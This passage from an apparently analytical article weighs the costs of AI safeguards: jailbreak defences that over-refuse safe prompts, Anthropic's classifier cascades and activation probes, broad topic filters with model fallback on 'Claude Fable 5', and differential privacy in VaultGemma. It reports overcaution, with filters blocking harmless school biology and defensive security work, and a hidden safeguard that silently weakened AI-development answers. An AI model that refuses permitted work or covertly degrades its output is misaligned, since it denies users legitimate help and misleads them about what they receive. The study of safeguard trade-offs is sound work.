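Self-Defend refused about 1.1 percentage points more of XSTest's safe prompts on Phi, and about 4.2 more on Gemma, for each percentage point of unsafe prompts it stopped. Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts when it answered them directly, but four in five when asked to check for harm first. Its school maths score also fell from 55% to 1%. The defence relies on the model's own judgement, and a small model can be reasonably good at answering prompts but very bad at judging whether they are harmful.

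Self-Paraphrase made Llama both less safe and less useful, so it is not really a trade-off. Rewording a request can remove the blunt phrasing that refusal training taught the model to recognise, while leaving the harmful aim intact. It also loses details the user wanted kept, and Llama's instruction-following score fell from 75% to 18%.

SmoothLLM's main drawback was the extra computation. It raised the number of tokens Llama wrote per request from about 500 to 3,000, and response time and energy use also rose about sixfold. Acceptance of unsafe prompts fell by only half a percentage point.

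These last results are a slightly unfair basis for judging SmoothLLM, the perplexity filter and Retokenization, which are all designed to stop text that has been tampered with. The study's safety test contains only plain unsafe requests in ordinary English, so it measures many of their drawbacks but little of their intended benefit. A developer facing such attacks might find SmoothLLM worth the extra computation, but would still have to address the perplexity filter's refusals.

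The study's figures also need some care. It lists XSTest as having 250 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, the reverse of the real numbers, but its percentages fit the real ones, so this is probably a slip. It reports using 1,000 ordinary requests, but the percentages fit about 254. The standard error on a 43% refusal rate would then be about 3 points, so the finding still holds. The partial refusal rates are unusable because, in one case, the partial and full refusal rates add up to 111%. The cost figures seem to leave out blocked requests, since average answers got 8% to 10% longer under a filter that refused more than two in five requests. All six models are far smaller than the best models companies sell, so Self-Defend might do much better with a more capable judge.

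### The same defence with different results

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, ran XSTest on the same Llama model with many of the same methods, so its results provide a partial check. In the table, "first study" means *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, and its figures include only full refusals.

| Defence | Unsafe accepted, first study | Safe refused, first study | Unsafe accepted, *SoK* | Safe refused, *SoK* |
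|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 2.0% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| Self-Reminder | 3.0% | 11.7% | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 31.5% | 2.8% | 6.5% | 33.2% |

Both studies found that Intention Analysis and Self-Reminder gave some protection but made models refuse many more safe prompts, and that SmoothLLM did little against plain requests. Their results for paraphrasing conflict. In one study the model accepted nearly a third of unsafe prompts, and in the other it refused a third of safe ones. Results for PriorityGoal are just as inconsistent, with 25.6% of unsafe prompts accepted in the first study and none in *SoK*. The studies used different judge models, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. The exact wording of a defence's instructions may matter as much as the idea behind it, so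 developers should be wary of choosing a defence from a published ranking without testing their own version.

Ready-made classifiers can also block safe prompts. In *SoK*'s test, Prompt Guard, a small model that detects attacks in the input, blocked every XSTest prompt, including the 250 safe ones.

### From 44% of traffic to under 2%

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a developer shifting a filter's trade-off between protection and usefulness, partly because the company published figures for a version that was too strict to use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an initial prototype built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set its thresholds to prioritize protection, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

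They then greatly expanded the written list of permitted subjects, which a model uses to generate harmless training examples. They also made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds. Under the same rules about weapons, the improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also let through fewer of the attacks written against the prototype, although nobody had yet tried to adapt those attacks to the new version. Resetting the thresholds moves the filter along the curve, but if protection held up as well as it seems to have, most of the improvement must come from a shift in the curve itself.

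In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed the shift more directly by holding the false positive rate fixed and varying how they built the classifier. Larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, and so did those trained on more data or more varied data.

The better-known figure of 0.38% comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons, so it is not simply a further improvement on 1.74%. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that the loss was zero, since a filter added to a model can block more answers but can't unblock any. It mostly shows that 5,000 conversations are too few to measure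 such a rare event well.

The low rate was also partly a design decision. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals of harmless requests under set limits, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from the public WildChat collection. They then had to find out how much protection they could get within those limits. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

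The filter added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Inputs from Claude.ai users averaged about 19,300 tokens, including earlier context, and responses were about 600 tokens, so nearly all the added cost came from having a second model process the input.

Delay was less of a problem because the output classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it, so users can start reading at once. At each token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the score gets too high. In automated tests, it stopped the answer only after harmful detail had appeared in about 1.2% of attack attempts.

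### A cheap first stage and an expensive second one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. The change improved protection and reduced refusals, but it needed 50% more computation than the older design.

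To reduce the computing, they put two classifiers in sequence, an arrangement called a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. If the small classifier flags a share $f_1$ of harmless requests, and the large one also flags a share $f_2$ of those, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = f_1 \cdot f_2.$$

The small classifier can therefore flag many harmless requests, because a false flag uses extra computing time but doesn't by itself block an answer. It also needs a low threshold for flagging, because the large classifier checks only the requests that the small one flags. In the earlier threshold example, even the better filter had to flag 4.7% of harmless requests to catch 99% of harmful ones. That would be a bad refusal rate, but it is acceptable for sending requests to a second check.

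The computing cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the small and large classifiers and $e$ is the share of traffic passed on. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much as running the large classifier on everything. About 77% of what remained was the cost of the small classifier. Cutting the bill much further meant finding a first stage that cost almost nothing.

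Cunningham and colleagues found one inside the model they were protecting. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which it normally discards once it has produced the next token. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b).$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

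A probe that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and in a simple filter a single alarm would end the answer. The researchers addressed this during training by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would count for little, and by penalising it most for confident alarms in harmless exchanges.

In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This works better than either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. If two filters like the weaker one in the threshold example made completely independent errors, averaging their scores would cut the share of harmless requests blocked from 36% to about 12% while still catching 95%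 of harmful ones. The gain is smaller in practice because real filters' errors overlap.

The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the requests that the probe had marked as suspicious.

Anthropic's self-assessment monitor similarly takes little compute, because the model still has the conversation in its working memory and needs only a short extra instruction and a few tokens to assess it. Zhang and colleagues report that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. That would be 20 times too many for a filter that aimed to block 0.05% of traffic, but the monitor only selects conversations for review.

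### How much better is the newest system?

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions, with computing measured relative to the older design.

| System | Computing for the filter | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

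Paid testers found 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts against the oldest design, 0.009 against each of the next two, and 0.005 against the newest, though the last figure is based on a single finding.

The newest system needs about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which used the most of any version, and about 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic estimates that it still adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Part of the saving came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, which gave a threefold reduction without the cascade or the probe.

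Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, which were measured with different rules and thresholds and in different periods. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. Compared with that rebuilt design, the newest system cuts refusals by about a third. It also refuses more than the two versions before it, so a developer with plenty of computing power and users who have little patience for refusals might prefer the cascade without the probe.

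Even that comparison is rough, because the four systems guarded different models at different times. The newest figure comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, when the filter ran in the background on real traffic. Anthropic calls this figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is a flag rate that also counts harmful requests.

All these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them without access to its traffic. They also cover only weapons that few customers have any reason to ask about. As with the poisons units earlier, a low average can hide heavy losses for people who work on related subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't report by how much.

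There is less public evidence for other subjects. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claimed in October 2026 a false positive rate below 0.1% for a system designed to stop rivals from copying Claude's abilities by collecting its outputs. Cybersecurity is as difficult for filters as it is for refusal training. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cyber requests for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the heavily filtered Fable 5, and said its classifiers would continue to block some harmless ones.

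## What did the broad filters on Claude Fable 5 cost its users?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered whole subjects, not only weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of security organisations got Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filters.

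### Why the filters were so broad

Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking questions about weapons was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and about models that had become better at real laboratory tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, despite having no explicit training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

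Harmless and harmful biology also overlap heavily. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only the requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

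The filters seem to have given real protection. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. These results make it unlikely that the whole loss of usefulness was a Goodhart effect, but they don't show how much protection a narrower filter would have kept.

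Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the remaining sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

### A restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 still answered requests about developing advanced language models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less effective. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, in which the company wrote that the safeguard covered work such as building training infrastructure and designing AI chips, and that users would not see it. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

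That percentage probably understates the harm. An engineer who receives a refusal can use another tool, but one who receives weakened code may spend days searching her own work for the fault. Other engineers also have reason to doubt answers that Fable 5 did not weaken.

After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden intervention with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the apology on his blog, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

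Anthropic has since also restricted some of these skills in training. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company limited the November models' gains in areas such as improving language model architectures, where they now perform about as well as the cheaper Opus 5.5. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, this limit also applies to verified customers, who can avoid filters.

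### What fallback saves and what it loses

Suppose a filter flags a share $f$ of legitimate tasks. On those tasks the strong model would succeed at a rate $q_s$ and the fallback model at a rate $q_w$. The share of all tasks lost is then

$$\text{refusal: } f\,q_s, \qquad \text{fallback: } f\,(q_s - q_w).$$

Fallback loses nothing if the two models are equally good at the flagged tasks, but it is no better than refusal if only the stronger model can do them.

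With fallback, a person who makes a harmful request still gets Opus 4.8's answer unless that model refuses, so the filter withholds only the newer model's extra ability. A biologist with a legitimate request loses the same extra ability. A developer can reduce the biologist's loss without changing the classifier by switching to a better fallback model, as Anthropic did when it began sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but this also gives more help to anyone whose harmful request that model answers.

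In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic and users see a notice. Firms that call the model from their own software get a refusal instead, unless they request fallback in every call (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Programmers can easily forget to do this in the separate calls that programs often build for retry buttons and for subagents (helper copies of the model that work on part of a task).

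Once a block has switched a conversation to Opus 4.8, the system sends later messages there directly. If the filter flags the third message of a 20-message conversation, Opus 4.8 handles 18 of the messages, but this counts as only one block. Anthropic counts sessions instead of blocks, which avoids this problem, but a conversation that switched at the first message counts the same as one that switched at the last.

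Money is a smaller part of the loss. Bricken and colleagues write that Anthropic does not charge for the input when a filter blocks a request before any output appears. Anthropic also charges only a tenth of the usual input price when Opus 4.8 has to process the conversation again.

### What outsiders measured

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from several independent evaluators. Some let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions, and some also counted each refusal as a failure.

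| Test | Flagged | Score with fallback | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% | 64.9 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 9% | 53% | – |
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | – | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | about 35% | 22.0% | – |

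The gap between each pair of Vals AI scores is the share of questions that Fable 5's filters stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The gap is only 0.2 percentage points on the overall index but nearly 38 points on GPQA Diamond, so the filters must have stopped at least that share of the GPQA questions. Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond when refusals were counted as failures.

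A user with fallback turned on would hardly have noticed the switch on GPQA, where the score was still 93%, because the test is easy enough for both models that swapping one for the other makes little difference. On Agents' Last Exam, which is harder, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were probably no harder than the others, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of the full set. If Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks too, fallback saved about three quarters of the successes that a refusal would have lost.

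These figures are slightly inconsistent. With 35% of tasks diverted, the two pass rates should average 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks differently or used different subsets.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, self-published and apparently unreviewed test, used much easier questions. It took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and sent each to Fable 5 separately.

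| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable's filters blocked 43, including one about natural selection in giraffes. That 36% rate depends on the mix of subjects, since the filters blocked no questions in mathematics or philosophy. They blocked a larger share of questions in school biology than in virology, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if they treated both alike, so the test doesn't establish that they were stricter on school biology. The results do suggest that the filters made little distinction between school biology and virology, a subject close to weapons research.

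The filter blocked none of the MMLU computer security questions, although Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its own cybersecurity questions. The MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, while Vals AI's may have required the kind of practical work the cyber classifier targets.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is consistent with all of these results, just as the filter in the poisons-unit example could block 1% of all requests but half of those units' requests. The evaluators chose difficult, varied questions, which involve far more science than ordinary use does. If nearly every biology session fell back, the 5% figure mainly means that fewer than one session in 20 concerned biology, and a biologist's own rate could have been close to 100%.

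### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until 1 July.

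Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's account, the new classifier added very little protection against that technique. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests. An attacker could therefore get the same help from Opus 4.8 unless that model's own safeguards stopped him. The classifier scored 99% against one known technique, but programmers lost work and little harm was prevented, which comes close to a Goodhart effect. The classifier might also stop related, more dangerous techniques, but only tests on attacks outside its training would show that.

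Anthropic had another reason to accept the extra false positives, which was the risk of another suspension. Assuming steady traffic, sending every session to an older model for 19 days affects as many sessions as a 5% fallback rate does in 380 days. If one bypass can lead to another suspension, a stricter filter may preserve more usefulness than it loses, even when the bypass is harmless. In that case the filter would be protecting access to the model, which a developer should not report as a reduction in misuse.

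### Fewer blocks, but how many misses?

On 7 August Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier. Staff had rewritten its rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and produced new training data. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology would benefit most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so the nurse's question about paracetamol could trigger it too if the classifier treated it as toxicology rather than clinical work.

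Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the 85% figure refers only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August claim covered all biology fallbacks. The two claims agree only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks came from such requests.

The same post reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, which it also describes as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is not allowed to write exploits for software vulnerabilities, but it is now allowed to look for them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block much the same behaviour. The post compares against the previous filters on Fable 5, which presumably included that classifier, so some of the improvement may only reverse the tightening after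 the suspension.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 must have concerned cybersecurity. Multiplying the successive reductions would leave cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their level before September and biology blocks at about 9% of their level at launch. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and in different units.

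Anthropic may have improved its filters or only loosened them, and either could produce the same headline. The better filter in the bell-curve example blocks 4.7% of harmless requests when set to catch 99% of harmful ones. Raising its threshold can cut the harmless requests blocked by 85%, to 0.7%, but the filter then catches only 94% of harmful requests and misses about six times as many as before. A retrained classifier could make the same cut and still catch 99% if it separated harmful from harmless requests by 4.8 standard deviations instead of 4.

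According to Anthropic, the August change moved the boundary to let more requests through and also used a classifier that was better at telling harmless biology from dual-use biology. The company checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful content. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned two outside organisations to test the cyber filters and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It says the filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

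The evidence doesn't include the share of harmful requests that each version failed to catch, measured on the same attacks before and after each change. The absence of a critical jailbreak doesn't establish that share, because a filter could let through many more minor attacks without allowing a critical one.

For biology, it seems likely that the trade-off itself improved, because a filter that blocks questions about giraffes has plenty of room to improve without letting through anything dangerous. The cybersecurity figures are harder to interpret because the rules changed as well. Anthropic gave up some protection in September if finding vulnerabilities counts as misuse, but corrected the old filter's mistakes if it counts as legitimate work.

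Some loss remained after the September changes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two share the same underlying model, so most of the five-point gap probably comes from Fable's stricter filters, although some of it could be chance.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 is less reliable. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5's score counts every task where a filter intervened as a zero, and part of the gain may come from a change in how interventions were scored.

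One independent test suggests that Fable 5.2 still diverts defensive work. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff describes an evaluation in which a request for a plan to harden an application went to Opus 4.8. Models also refused system hardening more often than any other task in Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders. Le Goff adds that the 55% reduction in false positives comes from the company's own trials and doesn't show how likely a particular user's request is to fall back.

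### Compared with what?

Anthropic argues that the broad filters made Fable 5 more useful overall, because without them the company would have held the model back for "weeks or months" while it improved its safeguards. This is right if the alternative was no release. Programmers and lawyers gained a stronger model in June, and biologists still had Opus 4.8. Firms whose software received refusals could also keep calling Opus 4.8 directly.

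Biologists and security workers lost a great deal compared with what Fable 5 would have offered them without filters. But an unfiltered release was never realistic if Anthropic was right that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It is more useful to compare the actual launch with two alternatives that Anthropic's choice between early release and delay leaves out: a narrower filter at launch, or broad filters with a much larger programme of verified access from the first day.

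The argument also weakens with time, because a delay would eventually have ended, whereas Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks five months after the first launch. Anthropic could reply that it needed those months of work, and perhaps the traffic from real users, to make the filters as precise as they are now.

Customers compare Fable with its competitors as well as its predecessors. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

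### Who can get past the filters

Verified access lets a developer keep strict filters for the public and relax them for people it has vetted. At launch, Anthropic offered this mainly to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software.

In October, Anthropic widened a second route, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Those who qualify get fewer blocks and can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its general models still block most cyber work. Liu, who applied to the programme, compares it in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which he had also enrolled.

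Biologists waited longer for access. In late August Anthropic offered scientists discounted subscriptions, but biology and chemistry researchers could use only its Opus-class models. It had just enrolled the first participants in a separate life sciences programme developed with the US government. IntuitionLabs described that programme as invite-only after the September launch, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November organisations could apply to both programmes.

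Vetting means the model doesn't have to judge claims typed into a prompt, but it excludes people who do legitimate work without the backing of a suitable institution, such as students and independent researchers. It also makes a stolen account from a verified organisation more valuable.

Anthropic also offers some of the restricted ability without vetting each customer. Its Claude Security product, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. The product limits what customers can do with the model, so a firm can find vulnerabilities in its own code but would still need approval to have Mythos attempt a break-in.

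## What does differential privacy cost?

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the model. This guards against leakage, whereas refusal training and filters mostly guard against misuse. The limit holds against every attack, including future ones, but it also prevents the model from learning a useful fact that appears in only one record.

### What ε and δ mean

A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

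$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outcomes. An outcome can be the finished model or anything that someone later does with it.

Suppose $D$ includes a particular patient's record and $D'$ leaves it out. With ε = 2, no outcome is more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely with the record as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. An attacker who was 50% sure that the record was in the training data can therefore become at most 88% sure, and one who was only 1% sure can become about 7% sure. With ε = 8, the attacker who started at 50% could become 99.97% sure.

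The developer chooses what counts as one record, which could be a block of text, a whole document or everything one person wrote. The guarantee covers only training data, so it doesn't protect what users later type into prompts.

### How private training works

Models normally learn from batches of examples. For each batch, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to each weight, and then adjusts the weights. The standard private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), works as follows:

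1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, so that an unusual record cannot push the model further than an ordinary one.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size $B$ and adjust the weights.

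In symbols, the gradient used for the update is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Private training adds noise to the sum of the gradients before dividing by the batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained privately from the start with σ = 0.614. Across all the weights, the noise has a total length of about $0.614 \times \sqrt{10^9} \approx 19{,}400$ times $C$. With a batch of 4,096 examples, the averaged noise would be about 4.7 times $C$, while the averaged gradient can never be longer than $C$. With VaultGemma's actual batch of about 518,000, the averaged noise was about 0.04 times $C$. A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the gradient, because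 noise from different steps partly cancels out, but it learns more slowly.

Batches this large need a lot of computing. Each step processed about 530 million tokens, so 100,000 steps processed roughly 53 trillion, or about four passes through the 13-trillion-token dataset. Training used 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Sinha and colleagues also limited each sequence to 1,024 tokens, partly to make the large batches feasible.

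### Why the privacy has to be recalculated

A larger batch also includes each record more often, which gives the record more chances to leave a trace. If a developer increases the batch size without changing σ, ε rises. For training runs with many steps, a common approximation makes the total privacy loss depend on

$$\frac{B}{N}\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $T$ the number of steps. The table applies it to an invented dataset of a million records, with 10,000 training steps, ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001.

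| Batch size | σ needed | Noise per weight after averaging, as a share of $C$ | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.00036 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 4.1 | 0.00020 | 200 |
| 200,000 | 40 | 0.00020 | 2,000 |

Increasing the batch size from 2,000 to 20,000 takes ten times as much computation and cuts the noise by a little over 40%. If the developer left σ at 0.71, the noise would fall tenfold, but ε would rise from 2 to about 33. Another tenfold increase in batch size barely reduces the noise. Once σ is well above 1, the expression is close to $B\sqrt{T}/(N\sigma)$, so keeping it fixed means raising σ in proportion to $B$, which leaves the averaged noise $\sigma/B$ unchanged. The developer can then reduce the noise only by collecting more records, training for fewer steps or accepting a larger ε. With ten million records and a batch of 200,000, the noise would be ten times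 lower.

### Trading privacy, computing and usefulness

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google Research post also titled *VaultGemma*, summarise scaling laws for private language models that McKenna and colleagues published the same year. The laws predict a model's training loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. This ratio links usefulness to privacy, because how low it can go depends on the developer's privacy, computing and data budgets. Sinha and McKenna report that loosening the privacy limit brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing or data.

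Sinha and colleagues refined the method for VaultGemma. They tried seven learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) for every combination of model size and noise ratio, and estimated the best rate from a fitted curve. They also trained for five lengths to predict how the loss would fall with more steps. Their final prediction was within 1% of VaultGemma's actual loss.

Private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from McKenna's research in which, with $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters and the best ordinary one has about 10 billion. With the same amount of computing, the smaller model can process roughly a hundred times as much text, which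 private training needs to dilute the noise.

Comparing a private model with an ordinary one of the same size understates how much usefulness is lost to privacy, because a developer with VaultGemma's computing budget and no privacy requirement would probably have trained a larger and better model.

### What VaultGemma lost

Even at the same model size, the loss in usefulness is large. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma, which has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All scores are percentages.

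| Test | Expected from guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gap in points | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 12 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 20 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 22 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 9 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 3 | – |
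| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 7 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia without answer options) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 29 | 6.0 |

The gap averages about 14 points but varies with the ability tested. VaultGemma answers fewer than a third as many trivia questions correctly as Gemma 3 but does nearly as well on questions about social situations. Two of its scores are also worse than they look, since it barely beats guessing on ARC-Challenge, and a model that always said yes would score about 62% on BoolQ.

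Google's download page, *VaultGemma 1B*, calls the loss an expected trade-off for strong privacy. But some of the gap has other causes, because Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in training data and design. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair overall, although GPT-2 is clearly ahead on HellaSwag. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is higher even than Gemma 3's, which looks odd and may be an error.

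VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page still listed only the 1-billion-parameter version.

### What the privacy bought

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted both exact copies and near-copies, in which up to 10% of the text differed. They found none from VaultGemma, but some from every earlier Gemma model.

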